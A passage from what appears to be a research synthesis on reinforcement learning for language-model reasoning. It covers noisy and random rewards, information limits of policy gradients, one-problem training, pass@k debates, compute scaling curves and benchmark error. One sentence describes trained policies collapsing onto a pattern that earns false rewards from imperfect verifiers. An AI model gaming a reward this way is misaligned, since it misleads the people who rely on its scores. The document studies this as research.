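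Shao and colleagues also rewarded responses at random. Gupta and Joshi report that this raised the MATH-500 accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Zhu and Kang's relabelling doesn't explain this result, because a random reward uses no labels that could actually be correct.

A random reward has a Youden's index of zero, so without clipping, training on fresh responses should drift with no preferred direction. Shao and colleagues propose that clipping creates a preferred direction. Clipping restricts rare tokens more than common ones, so training with even an uninformative reward can reinforce what the model already tends to write. Qwen2.5-Math tends to reason in the style of computer code, and doing so more often would raise accuracy if this style suits the problems.

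The effect depended on the model family. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse. Even for Qwen, most of the gain disappeared on AIME 2025, a newer set of competition problems.

Later reanalyses disagree about the cause. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2026) points to the presence of test problems in Qwen's training data. Given the first 60% of a MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed the rest in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a new benchmark without this overlap, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Exploration vs. Exploitation* (2026) calculates that the bias from clipping is too small to carry a useful signal, and reports that random rewards also produced gains on models outside the Qwen family. It attributes the gains to the strength of the starting model.

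These explanations can overlap, because a model that remembers a benchmark already tends strongly toward correct answers on it. But memorization can't explain gains in models that never saw the problems, and clipping can't explain them either if its effect is as small as *Exploration vs. Exploitation* calculates. The studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models, so they don't isolate the cause. Whatever the cause, a higher MATH-500 score for a Qwen model is weak evidence that its reward was informative.

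### Why the studies disagree

The studies that found noise nearly harmless mostly flipped grades at random and left correct responses with the higher average reward. Zhu and Kang's incorrect answer keys instead rewarded the same wrong answer every time and rejected the correct one. The title claims of *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* and *Noisy Data is Destructive* are therefore compatible. Persistent errors alone don't explain the difference, because Zhang's leaky tests also made the same mistakes every time and did no measurable harm. Unlike the incorrect keys, those tests still rewarded correct programs. The collapses in Egashira and colleagues' experiments also required a pattern that earns false rewards on many prompts and usually comes with wrong answers.

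This account doesn't explain why Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at a flip rate that Qwen2.5-7B tolerated. It is also unclear when random errors only delay training. OLMo3-7B ended 13.5 points below the clean result when the verifier randomly rejected half its correct answers, while the smaller Qwen model lost 1.5 points. Longer training might close such gaps, but no one has run these experiments long enough to find out.

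Advice on choosing a verifier also conflicts. Gupta and Joshi attribute to Plesner and colleagues a recommendation to avoid false positives first, and contrast it with Rad and colleagues' advice to maximize Youden's index. Plesner and colleagues now state that their experiments don't establish a general preference for precision. Experiments that compare random false positives with random false negatives at equal rates have mixed results. False positives lowered scores by one to two points more than false negatives did in the runs by Rad and colleagues, in *The Illusion of Diversity*, and with the Qwen model that Egashira and colleagues trained. But OLMo3-7B lost 7.4 points more when the verifier rejected half of the correct answers than when it accepted half of the wrong ones.

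Most of this evidence also comes from Qwen models. Of the 46 studies in the synthesis that train a policy, 44 use one, and the experiments with random rewards show how unusual these models can be.

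## Experiments on how much data reward-based training needs

A pass-or-fail grade contains at most one bit of information, however long the response. If the policy succeeds with probability $p$, the average information in one grade is its *entropy*,

$$H(p)=-p\log_2p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

The grade on a response supplies 1 bit of information when half of the responses succeed and about 0.08 bit when one in 100 does. For a response of 10,000 tokens, that is at most 0.0001 bit per token. Supervised training, in which a model imitates a written solution, uses every token as a target. At a typical rate of about 1 bit per token, a solution of the same length supplies up to 10,000 bits. Dwarkesh Patel adds that long responses also take more computation to generate, so reward-based training gets fewer samples per unit of computation as well as fewer bits per sample.

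### How few bits training can use

In Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), Schulman and colleagues turn this count into a bound. For one response, the REINFORCE update is $g=sA$, where $s$ is the score and $A$ the advantage. The score depends only on the policy and the sampled text, so by itself it contains no information about the unknown reward function $r$. Anything the update reveals about $r$ must come through $A$:

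$$I(g;r)\le I\big((s,A);r\big)=I(A;r\mid s)\le H(A).$$

$I$ is *mutual information*, the number of bits that one quantity provides about another, and every term is conditional on the training history. With a 0/1 reward and a fixed baseline, $A$ has only two values, so the bound is 1 bit regardless of model size. Schulman and colleagues limit the claim to policy gradients, since an algorithm that also learned to predict its environment could extract more information from each episode.

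A small number of parameters should be able to store so few bits. *Low-rank adaptation* (LoRA) freezes the model and trains only a small adapter added to its weight matrices. In an experiment on the MATH data set, about 10,000 problems with 32 responses each supplied at most 320,000 bits. Training the smallest standard adapter for Llama-3.1-8B, with about 3 million parameters, reached the same peak accuracy as training all 8 billion parameters of the model. In supervised training, small adapters fell behind once the data exceeded their capacity. The reward-based result is consistent with the bound but does not test it closely, because 3 million parameters can store far more than 320,000 bits.

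In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) used much smaller adapters to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K. Training used about 90,000 responses (7,500 problems, four responses each, three passes).

| Trained parameters | Accuracy with GRPO | Accuracy with supervised training |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76% | 76% |
| 13 | 91% | 83% |
| 120 | 95% | 84% |

The 13 parameters occupy 208 bits, so the trained adapter retained at most 208 of the up to 90,000 bits it received. This suggests that the model already had most of the skill and training only had to select it. Supervised training did worse with the same number of parameters, but it used solutions the model had not written, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the amount of information. Part of the 15-point gain may also come from answer format. In a different evaluation setup, the model scored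 88.2% on GSM8K before training, and training 13 parameters on harder problems raised this to 91.8%. Across six benchmarks in that setup, training 13 parameters gave 66% of the average gain from training the whole model, and training 196 gave 87%.

The number of bits learned is a poor predictor of how much a policy improves. *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (2021) treats information as a means to reward. The bound limits how many reward functions training can tell apart, but not how much each distinction improves accuracy. One bit that leads a model to put its answer in the required box can raise accuracy on every prompt, while thousands of bits about the wording of one solution may not raise it on any.

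Entropy can also overstate the useful information in a reward. A reward decided by a coin flip has an entropy of 1 bit but no connection to correctness. The verifier from the earlier example, which accepts 90% of correct and 20% of incorrect responses, gives about 0.40 bit of information about correctness when half of the responses are correct. *Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (2026) makes a related distinction between the information available in a reward and the part that remains after filtering and reaches the update.

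### One prompt, a million responses

The one-problem runs of Wang and colleagues used a single prompt but sampled 1,024 new responses at each step. The table shows how many responses each run had generated when it reached its best MATH500 score. The base model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, scored 36.0%.

| Training data | Responses | Gain in points | Points per 10,000 responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| One problem, no reward, only a bonus for varied output | 20,000 | 27.4 | 13.4 |
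| One number theory problem | 20,000 | 28.0 | 13.7 |
| Another number theory problem | 225,000 | 34.6 | 1.5 |
| The wind-speed problem | 1.9 million | 38.0 | 0.2 |
| 1,209 problems | 1.2 million | 39.2 | 0.3 |
| 7,500 problems | 1.2 million | 39.4 | 0.3 |

Most of the gain can come within 20 training steps and without any reward. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the improvement from training on some single problems, and on full data sets, to the model learning the expected answer format. The last 10 points or so took about 60 to 100 times as many responses.

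The reward does contribute to those last points. On the wind-speed problem, the policy gradient reached 71.8% without the bonus for varied output and 75.6% with it. When Wang and colleagues replaced the label with a number the model never guessed, accuracy reached only 64.4%, about the same as without a reward. With the label 4, a wrong answer the model could learn to produce, accuracy reached 57.0%.

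The reward matters more for some models than for others. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the bonus alone raised the average over six benchmarks by 2.6 points, while training on the wind-speed problem raised it by 17.8. For Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the bonus alone added 2.0 points and training on the problem added only 1.5. The evidence that models can learn to reason from one problem therefore comes mainly from Qwen's mathematics models. Wang and colleagues also chose the best checkpoints by test performance, which biases the comparison with the base model in favour of every trained model.

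One prompt can keep supplying useful samples because the policy writes new responses at every step. Even at 99% accuracy on the training problem, about 8% of groups of eight responses contain a failure, so about 10 of the 128 groups in each step provide a signal, or 10,000 over 1,000 steps. This may help explain why test accuracy kept rising long after training accuracy levelled off. For the problem behind the 73.6% result, training accuracy levelled off before step 100, but the average over the six benchmarks rose by 9.9 points between steps 500 and 2,000. The bonus for varied output probably helps produce such groups. Without it, training on the wind-speed problem brought little further improvement after step 150.

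*One Sample to Rule Them All*, mentioned earlier, also reports large gains from training on one problem. Such gains are harder to interpret for Qwen models. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) found in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* that even random rewards raised the mathematics scores of Qwen2.5-Math-7B when training used only 100 mathematics prompts. With 10,000 general prompts, the scores barely improved or fell. Training on a narrow set of prompts can thus strengthen what a model already tends to do, even when the reward is uninformative.

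### Planting and removing a solution

In their main experiments, Clay and colleagues controlled what the model could do before reward-based training. The task was to produce a particular film quotation, and only the exact words earned the reward. They first used supervised training to teach the quotation to one version of each model and suppress it in another. The table shows how often each version produced the quotation before and after reward-based training.

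| Model | Unmodified | Quotation planted |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.00% → 0.00% | 42.8% → 100.0% |
| Qwen2-7B | 3.52% → 99.9% | 28.75% → 99.6% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48% → 10.0% | 14.04% → 98.7% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31% → 0.71% | 7.96% → 92.5% |

All four models with the quotation suppressed stayed at zero. The largest unmodified model never produced the quotation in 10,000 samples and learned nothing, so model size didn't make up for a missing solution. These results agree with the coverage theorems. Partial credit for similar text raised Qwen3-1.7B to nearly 50%. But the planted version reached lower final accuracy with partial credit than with the exact reward, probably because near misses also earned credit.

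Clay and colleagues repeated the experiment with a competition problem and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which solved it in 3.9% of attempts. Rewarding only the final answer raised this to 10.2%. When a model judge also gave credit for five intermediate results, the success rate rose to 92.2%. They conclude that a sufficiently dense and accurate reward can teach behaviour that the base model almost never produces.

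The evidence supports a narrower claim, that step-by-step credit can make a rare solution common. A success rate of 3.9% is not vanishingly small, and the version with the answer suppressed never solved the problem under either reward, though it learned to earn partial credit. The five intermediate results came from the known solution to the one problem used for both training and testing, so the experiment does not show that the model can then solve new problems.

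The initial success rate alone doesn't determine the final one. With an all-or-nothing reward, Qwen2-7B's success rate rose from 3.5% to 99.9% on the quotation, but Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's rose only from 3.9% to 10.2% on the competition problem.

### Component skills and complete solutions

A model that never solves a task may lack a necessary skill, or it may have all the skills but fail to combine them. Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, separated these cases using two operations on five-digit strings. One moves the first digit to the end, and the other adds three to the first digit, dropping any carry. Each problem required two to four operations, with at least one of each kind, and the model earned the reward only if every intermediate string was correct.

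The models' supervised training differed in whether it included practice on the separate operations and in how many combined examples it contained. Each model then received 150 GRPO updates. The table shows single-attempt success rates on new combined problems before and after those updates. The rates after the updates are averages over three runs.

| Earlier supervised training | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
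|---|---|---|---|
| Both operations, no combinations | 0% → 0% | 0% → 47.6% | 0% → 0% |
| Rotation only, 100 combinations | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| Rotation only, 300 combinations | 0.3% → 17.2% | 0.1% → 23.4% | 0.5% → 39.9% |
| Both operations, 100 combinations | 6.4% → 45.2% | 54.8% → 97.9% | 4.6% → 31.1% |
| Both operations, 300 combinations | 75.1% → 98.8% | 96.0% → 98.9% | 19.2% → 86.8% |

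In the first row, all three models performed each operation almost perfectly on its own, but two of them learned nothing from GRPO because they never sampled a complete solution. The component skills did make the combined examples more useful. After 100 of these examples, models that had practised both operations sometimes solved the task, while models that had practised only one did not.

Qu found rare early successes in the training logs for Gemma, which had appeared to learn without any. Before GRPO, the model had solved 6 of 2,000 training prompts at least once in 64 attempts each, which implies an average success rate of at least about one in 21,000 attempts. At that rate, a test with 150 problems and 64 attempts each has about a 64% chance of finding no successes, so a score of zero does not show that training has nothing to reinforce.

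Measuring component skills separately can also mislead. Models that had seen the addition only in combinations used it correctly there but almost always failed to perform it alone. Qu acknowledges that the experiments do not show whether measuring component skills improves predictions beyond measuring complete solutions.

### Pass@k and the dispute over new abilities

GRPO also raised the pass@64 of Qu's models, which is the chance that a model solves a problem at least once in 64 attempts. For Qwen2.5-1.5B in the last row of the table, it rose from 53% to 97%. If a model solves a prompt with probability $p$ on each attempt, its pass@k on that prompt is $1-(1-p)^k$.

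Since $p$ is unknown, researchers draw $n\ge k$ responses, count the $c$ correct ones and compute

$$\widehat{\text{pass@}k}=1-\binom{n-c}{k}\bigg/\binom{n}{k}.$$

The ratio is the share of all sets of $k$ responses that contain no correct one. The estimate thus averages over every such set, which makes it an unbiased U-statistic. Substituting $c/n$ for $p$ gives values that are too low on average. With one correct response in ten and $k=5$, the unbiased estimate is 0.50 and the substitution gives 0.41.

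In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), Yue, Chen and colleagues found that trained models beat their base models when given few attempts per problem (small $k$) but often lost to them when given many (large $k$). The base models could already produce the reasoning that the trained models used. Six training algorithms gave similar results. By contrast, *distillation*, which trains a model on a stronger model's solutions, introduced new reasoning patterns. Yue and colleagues concluded that current reward-based training makes existing solutions more frequent without adding new ones.

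The curves can cross. Suppose, for example, that a base model has a 10% chance of solving each problem on any one try. After training, its chance is 90% on 60% of the problems and 0.1% on the rest.

| Attempts per problem | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 54% |
| 8 | 57% | 60% |
| 256 | Almost 100% | 69% |

Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, saw a similar pattern develop during training. Average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks kept rising, but pass@256 fell below the base model's after about 300 steps. They explain this by the effect of one problem on another. For a small step size $\eta$, an update on response $y$ to prompt $x$ changes the log-probability of another response $y'$ to prompt $x'$ by approximately

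$$\eta\,A(x,y)\,\big\langle\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x),\ \nabla\log\pi_\theta(y'\mid x')\big\rangle.$$

If the inner product is negative, reinforcing a correct answer to one problem makes a correct answer to the other less likely. Policies rarely sample correct answers to hard problems, so training has few chances to reverse this. In the experiments, the base model's correct solutions became less likely as training went on. This drop correlated strongly with losses in pass@128, which suggests that new correct solutions did not fully replace the old ones.

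Song, Kempe and Munos (2025), in *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, compared GRPO training with sampling the same number of responses from the unchanged base model. Over $t$ epochs, GRPO generated $16t$ responses to each training question. With both a Llama and a Qwen model, training solved new questions faster at first but eventually solved fewer in total than sampling did. On questions that neither method had solved, training also produced fewer distinct answers. These questions provide no correctness signal of their own, so the loss of variety must have spread from solved questions through the shared parameters.

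Song and colleagues counteracted this loss of variety with a bonus for answers the policy had rarely given to a question. The simplest version solved more training questions but did not consistently improve test results. A version that also penalized frequently repeated answers improved test scores at nearly every $k$ from 1 to 32. The loss therefore comes at least partly from the training method.

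Qu cites other studies that also found gains at large $k$. In Yuan and colleagues (2025), reinforcement learning taught models that knew two functions to combine them, and the models then used this ability in new settings. Bansal and colleagues (2026) found gains at both small and large $k$ when they applied reinforcement learning directly to partly pretrained models, but when supervised training came first, reinforcement learning mainly concentrated probability on existing solutions. Qu argues that the results conflict because the models started with different abilities. Pass@64 has little room to rise if the base model already solves a task in a few dozen attempts, but it can rise a great deal if complete solutions are rare but still appear during training.

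The number of samples drawn from the base model affects what counts as a new ability. Drawing more samples may turn up solutions that were missed before, but no finite number of samples can prove that a solution has zero probability. A solution that appears once in a million attempts is in the base model's distribution, but few users could draw enough samples to find it.

Guessing can inflate results at large $k$. Answers on AIME, a mathematics competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model that guesses at random has a 64% chance of being right at least once in 1,024 attempts. In practice, a model may choose among far fewer answers. Song and colleagues' base models gave fewer than 50 distinct answers per question on average, even with many samples. Qu recommends checking the reasoning in a sample of successful responses, as Yue and colleagues did. In Qu's own task, guessing plays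 little part because the verifier checks every intermediate string.

### Choosing prompts and reusing responses

Several methods are designed to avoid generating responses to prompts that provide no training signal. Koyluoglu's experiment, described earlier, can be used to compare them by the number of responses generated. The table gives gains over the untrained model after 250 updates.

| Selection of prompts | Gain in points | Responses generated | Points per 10,000 responses |
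|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 2.7 | 16,000 | 1.7 |
| Predicted from difficulty bins | 4.8 | 16,000 | 3.0 |
| The same, including the initial sorting | 4.8 | 320,000 | 0.15 |
| DAPO, discarding after generation | 5.0 | 34,000 | 1.5 |

DAPO gained the most per update but less per response than uniform selection. Uniform selection still might not outperform DAPO with 34,000 responses, because gains usually slow as training continues. Compared with DAPO, the initial sorting saves as many responses as it uses after about 17 runs that share its results.

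*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models under Data Scarcity* (Yu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) describes many other selection methods but does not compare their gains per response. Some can reduce the computation needed to generate responses. GRESO skips prompts whose rewards it predicts will not vary, and DOTS estimates a prompt's difficulty from its similarity to a small set of prompts with measured difficulty. PODS generates all responses and trains only on a subset with highly varied rewards, so it reduces computation in the update but not in generation.

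Selection can also reduce the number of problems people must write and label. Wang and colleagues cite LIMR, where training on 1,400 selected problems matched training on 8,500. In their own experiments with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, training on 16 selected problems gave an average score of 42.5%, compared with 40.2% for 16 random problems and 42.8% for all 1,209. But their selection rule required a preliminary 500-step run on the full set, which generated about 512,000 responses.

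The best prompt difficulty may depend on the goal of training. Prompts that the policy solves about half the time give the strongest signal, but Yu and colleagues warn that favouring the most useful data can weaken learning on rare cases. Nguyen and colleagues trained on problems the base model seldom solves and added a penalty for losing its existing solutions. Pass@k rose throughout training with their method but fell with ordinary GRPO. Because their method changes both the prompts and the penalty, this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of difficulty.

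Reusing old responses saves generating new ones, but another pass over the same grades can only extract more of the information they already contain about the reward. Old responses also become less useful as the policy changes, especially if they are long. In the *DeepSeekMath* experiment mentioned earlier, training on old responses kept up with training on fresh ones only at first. Reusing prompts with fresh responses avoids this problem, and it worked both in the one-problem runs and in the puzzle experiments of Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues.

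A *curriculum* orders problems so that the model can earn rewards before it faces the hardest ones. Suppose a task has ten steps and the model gets each right half the time. A complete solution takes 1,024 attempts on average. If the prompt supplies the first nine steps, the model needs two on average. Training can then supply eight steps, seven, and so on. If one success were enough to learn each step, the whole task would take about 20 attempts. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that curricula can take models beyond their base models' abilities, contrary to what Yue and colleagues concluded.

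Someone has to write the partial solutions, so the savings in responses come partly from supervised data. A small amount can be enough. Qu's Qwen3-1.7B model had both component skills, but 150 GRPO updates produced no gain without examples that combined them, compared with a gain of 39 points after supervised training on 100 such examples.

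## Evidence from large training runs and from rechecked benchmark gains

Most of the experiments so far used small models and no more than about two million responses. Large developers train for much longer. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) note that the reward-based training of DeepSeek-R1-Zero took 100,000 GPU-hours (one processor running for one hour is one GPU-hour). Their study used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to measure how performance grows with training.

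### A curve with a ceiling

Khatri and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on about 52,000 mathematics problems. Every 100 updates, the model wrote 16 responses to each of 1,000 problems that they had kept out of training. The pass rate $R$ on these problems after $C$ GPU-hours followed

$$R(C)=R_0+\frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}.$$

Here $R_0$ is the starting pass rate and $A$ is the ceiling that the curve approaches. Training achieves half of the possible gain at $C_{\text{mid}}$, and a larger $B$ makes the curve steeper. The curve is S-shaped when plotted against the logarithm of compute.

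In the standard run, $A$ was 0.61, $B$ was 1.92 and $C_{\text{mid}}$ was about 2,540 GPU-hours. The first pass through the problems took roughly 1,500 GPU-hours and 768,000 responses. If that rate held, the run reached half of its possible gain after about 1.3 million responses, 90% after 4 million and 97% after 8 million.

Khatri and colleagues tested the curve by fitting it to the early part of a run and then letting the run continue. The last two columns below follow from their fitted parameters. Scout is a larger model with 17 billion active parameters.

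| Run | Fitted up to | Continued to | Ceiling $A$ | Share of gain at end of fit | Share of gain at end of run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, standard batch | 8,000 hours | 16,000 hours | 0.610 | 90% | 97% |
| 8B, large batch | 50,000 hours | 100,000 hours | 0.645 | 93% | 98% |
| Scout | 16,000 hours | 45,000 hours | 0.710 | 90% | 98% |

The continued runs stayed close to the predictions, but most of the gain had already occurred by the end of the fitted period. The rise left to predict was at most three to six percentage points, even if the pass rate had started at zero. Predicting the steep part of the curve from the first few hundred hours would be a much harder test, but Khatri and colleagues usually leave out the first 1,500 hours because early training is erratic.

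The long run helped to choose between curve shapes. A power law fitted to its first 50,000 hours implied that the pass rate would eventually reach 100%, whereas the S-curve implied a limit of 64.5%. The actual pass rate levelled off near 65%.

### Which choices raised the ceiling

Khatri and colleagues first changed one part at a time in a recipe resembling GRPO. Two changes substantially raised the ceiling $A$. Computing the model's final layer in 32-bit precision raised it from 0.52 to 0.61. At lower precision, the software that generates responses and the software that trains on them assign slightly different probabilities to the same token, and these differences distort the importance ratios. The ceiling also rose when they replaced DAPO's clipped loss with GSPO or with CISPO, which caps the ratio but still trains on every token.

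They then combined the best choices into one recipe, ScaleRL, and reverted them one at a time. This time every ceiling stayed within the 0.02 margin of error, and the choices mainly affected speed. Reverting to DAPO's loss, for example, lowered $B$ from 2.01 to 1.77. The same choice can therefore raise the ceiling of one recipe but only the speed of another, probably because several of these fixes prevent the same instabilities.

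Three larger changes raised ScaleRL's ceiling. A bigger model raised it to 0.71. Allowing about 32,000 tokens per response instead of 14,000 raised it to 0.645, as did increasing the batch size from 768 to 2,048. The last two changes also slowed training, raising $C_{\text{mid}}$ to about 11,000 hours, so a short comparison would favour the setting with the lower ceiling. For example, if the pass rate starts at 0.3, the fitted curves for batch sizes of 512 and 2,048 cross only after about 34,000 GPU-hours.

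Khatri and colleagues found that, with the total batch fixed, using 8 to 32 responses per prompt gave nearly the same curve. This agrees with the gradient-error formula of Gong and colleagues, which has a flat optimum. *IsoCompute Playbook* (2026) reports that the best number of responses per prompt grows with the compute budget and then levels off. The results are compatible, since Khatri and colleagues tested only moderate batches and expect that larger ones might show clearer differences.

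### Later curves have different shapes

Later studies also find smooth improvement, but they fit different curves. Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, trained Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters with GRPO and measured the failure rate $L$, which is one minus the pass rate. For a model with $N$ parameters and compute $C$, they fitted

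$$\log L=-k(N)\log C+E(N),\qquad k(N)=\frac{K_{\max}}{1+N_0/N}.$$

Tan and colleagues found that larger models learn faster, but that the advantage levels off beyond about 32 billion parameters. A formula fitted to the smaller models predicted the learning speed of the 72-billion-parameter model well, and a formula of the same form fitted Llama models. Repeating a smaller set of problems up to 25 times did no significant harm when the total amount of training stayed the same, but 100 repetitions caused overfitting.

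Tan and colleagues' law has no ceiling, since the failure rate falls toward zero as compute grows. The same kind of curve gave a wrong limit of 100% for Khatri and colleagues' long training run. Tan and colleagues' largest Qwen model peaked at about 59% on the held-out problems, so their data don't show what happens near perfect accuracy.

Two company reports describe performance that rises linearly with the logarithm of training steps. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) shows this trend for both pass@1 and pass@16 on the training problems, and accuracy also rises on held-out tasks. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) reports log-linear gains over thousands of steps and a final score of 97.0% on AIME 2025. A linear trend can't continue for long from that score, because accuracy can't exceed 100%.

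The shapes conflict less than they seem to, because the middle of an S-curve is almost straight. Take $B=1.92$ and the stretch from 20% to 80% of the gain, over which compute grows about fourfold. A straight line through the ends of this stretch differs from the S-curve by at most 1.7% of the gain. On a gain of 30 points, that is half a point, which ordinary noise would hide. The two separate quickly afterwards:

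| Compute, relative to the end of the fit | S-curve, share of gain | Straight line, share of gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% |
| 2 | 94% | 109% |
| 4 | 98% | 138% |

In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B-Base with GRPO for 200 steps of 8,192 responses each, fitted the straight line and the S-curve to the results, and continued training to step 350. Within the fitted range, the two curves were often nearly indistinguishable. Beyond it, a run on mathematics problems followed the straight line more closely, while a run that added 5,000 coding problems levelled off like the S-curve. They also derive both curves as approximations to a simplified model of training, valid only over a limited range of compute.

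The curves therefore all show diminishing returns per response, since even a straight line on a logarithmic scale means that each equal gain requires doubling the compute. They differ on whether a ceiling is near. *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (2026) likewise treats these studies as a record of what each one changed rather than evidence for a single law.

### How far such curves can be trusted

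Khatri and colleagues repeated one ScaleRL setting three times, and the fitted ceiling varied by up to 0.015 in either direction. Tan and colleagues also ran each configuration three times. Three runs give only a rough idea of the variation. Meta's post reports no repeated runs and doesn't disclose the training data or the number of responses per step.

Tan and Cheng both report that their curves explain over 99% of the variation, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because neighbouring points come from the same training run. An accidental boost at step 100 is still present at step 110, so almost any smooth rising curve will fit well. There is also a selection effect, because the S-curve describes only recipes that stay stable. Khatri and colleagues' GRPO run became unstable after about 6,000 GPU-hours, when too many responses hit the length limit.

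Company runs also change several things at once. During training, Microsoft AI adjusted the clipping range after every step to keep the policy's outputs varied, discarded prompts that were too easy or too hard, and raised the length limit in stages from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens. The team also used self-distillation to restart training after crashes. The training curve shows that the whole system kept improving, but not how much of the improvement came from more samples.

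Most of the successful predictions were for held-out problems similar to the training problems. In Cheng and colleagues' runs, predictions were less reliable for coding and planning tests than for mathematics. Tan and colleagues found little transfer from mathematics to code or science, and their larger models got worse at logic puzzles.

*An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (Zheng, Lyle and colleagues, 2026) used stricter tests, but on game-playing networks rather than language models. Zheng and colleagues trained with five to ten seeds per configuration in the main experiments and checked predictions at 10 and 100 times the compute used for fitting. Average game scores did not extrapolate well, but a rating based on how often one agent outscored another did. In one game, the best model size temporarily shrank as compute grew. Zheng and colleagues therefore doubt that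 scaling laws exist for arbitrary tasks.

### What frontier results add

The ceiling of 0.645 applies to one 8-billion-parameter model, one recipe and one set of problems. Scout surpassed that model's performance with a sixth of the training compute, and the strongest current systems perform far better than both. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's model Claude, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Earlier that month, the startup Physical Superintelligence used an AI system to prove the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem in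 quantum computing theory, according to The Quantum Insider's *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (2026).

Given such results, the failures of small open models cannot be treated as limits of reward-based training in general. If a model with 1.5 billion parameters finds no solution in 64 attempts, that is evidence only about that model after the training it received.

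However, the proofs provide little evidence about sample complexity. A reader can't tell from them how many graded responses went into training, or how much reinforcement learning contributed compared with pretraining, model size and the computation spent on the problem. To estimate that contribution, researchers would need to train the same base model with and without the reinforcement learning stage and test both with the same computation budget.

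### The standard error of a benchmark score

Gains from training are usually measured on small tests, so the measured gain is itself an estimate. Suppose a test has $n$ questions, the policy solves question $i$ with probability $p_i$, and it writes $k$ responses to each question. If the questions are a random sample from a larger pool, the variance of the score is

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(p_i)}{n}+\frac{\mathbb E[p_i(1-p_i)]}{nk}.$$

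The first term comes from the choice of questions and the second from sampling responses. With one response per question, they sum to $\bar p(1-\bar p)/n$, where $\bar p$ is the average success rate. For 30 questions and 50% accuracy, this gives the standard error of about nine points mentioned earlier. Sampling more responses per question reduces only the second term.

Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, provide data that separate the two. They tested R1-Distill-1.5B, a small Qwen model trained on solutions from DeepSeek-R1, ten times on the 30 questions of AIME 2024. Its average score was 28.7%, with a standard deviation of 4.8 points between repetitions. Since the questions stayed the same, that spread comes from sampling responses. The formula then attributes another 6.7 points to the choice of questions:

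| Responses per question | Error from sampling responses | Error from choice of questions | Total standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.8 | 6.7 | 8.3 |
| 10 | 1.5 | 6.7 | 6.9 |
| 64 | 0.6 | 6.7 | 6.7 |

The second column is enough for a claim about these 30 questions only, but claims about competition mathematics in general require the last column. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten repetitions on small tests. This removes most of the sampling error, but only adding more questions can reduce the rest.

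Repeating an evaluation does not remove the errors its settings introduce. Changing the temperature, which controls how random the sampling is, shifted scores by up to 15 points across nine models. Running the same model on different computing clusters shifted its AIME 2024 score by up to 8 points. Tight length limits cut off long solutions, and instruction-tuned models did worse without their usual prompt template. Answer extraction also affects scores, because the checkers discussed earlier reject many correct answers over their format.

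The original papers differed widely in these settings. In the comparison by Hochlehnert and colleagues, some used one response per question and a limit of 3,000 tokens, while others used 64 responses and a limit of 32,768 tokens. *ReasonBENCH* (2025), which repeats evaluations of 12 reasoning models and 10 prompting strategies, also finds overlapping score distributions among models that would appear clearly ranked if each had only a single score.

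### Variation between training runs

Rerunning a training recipe with a different random seed produces a different model. Only more training runs can average out this variation, because repeating an evaluation just tests the same model again. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reran one recipe, changing only the seed, and the resulting spread was about twice as large as the error bar that evaluations usually report.

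The number of runs needed follows from a standard calculation. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference $\Delta$ between two training methods at the usual 5% level, each method needs about

$$m\approx\frac{15.7\,\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

runs, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between runs. *What Broke & Why* (2026) measured a $\sigma$ of about 5 points and gives matching numbers: 16 runs for a gain of 5 points, 44 for 3 points and about 99 for 2 points.

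Most published comparisons would not meet those numbers, but $\sigma$ is often much smaller. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026), with three runs per setting on a coding benchmark, reports standard deviations of about 0.7 to 1 point for a 7-billion-parameter model and at most about 0.5 for a 32-billion-parameter one. With a $\sigma$ of 1 point, four runs are enough by the formula to detect a 2-point gain, though a few more would be prudent because $\sigma$ must also be estimated.

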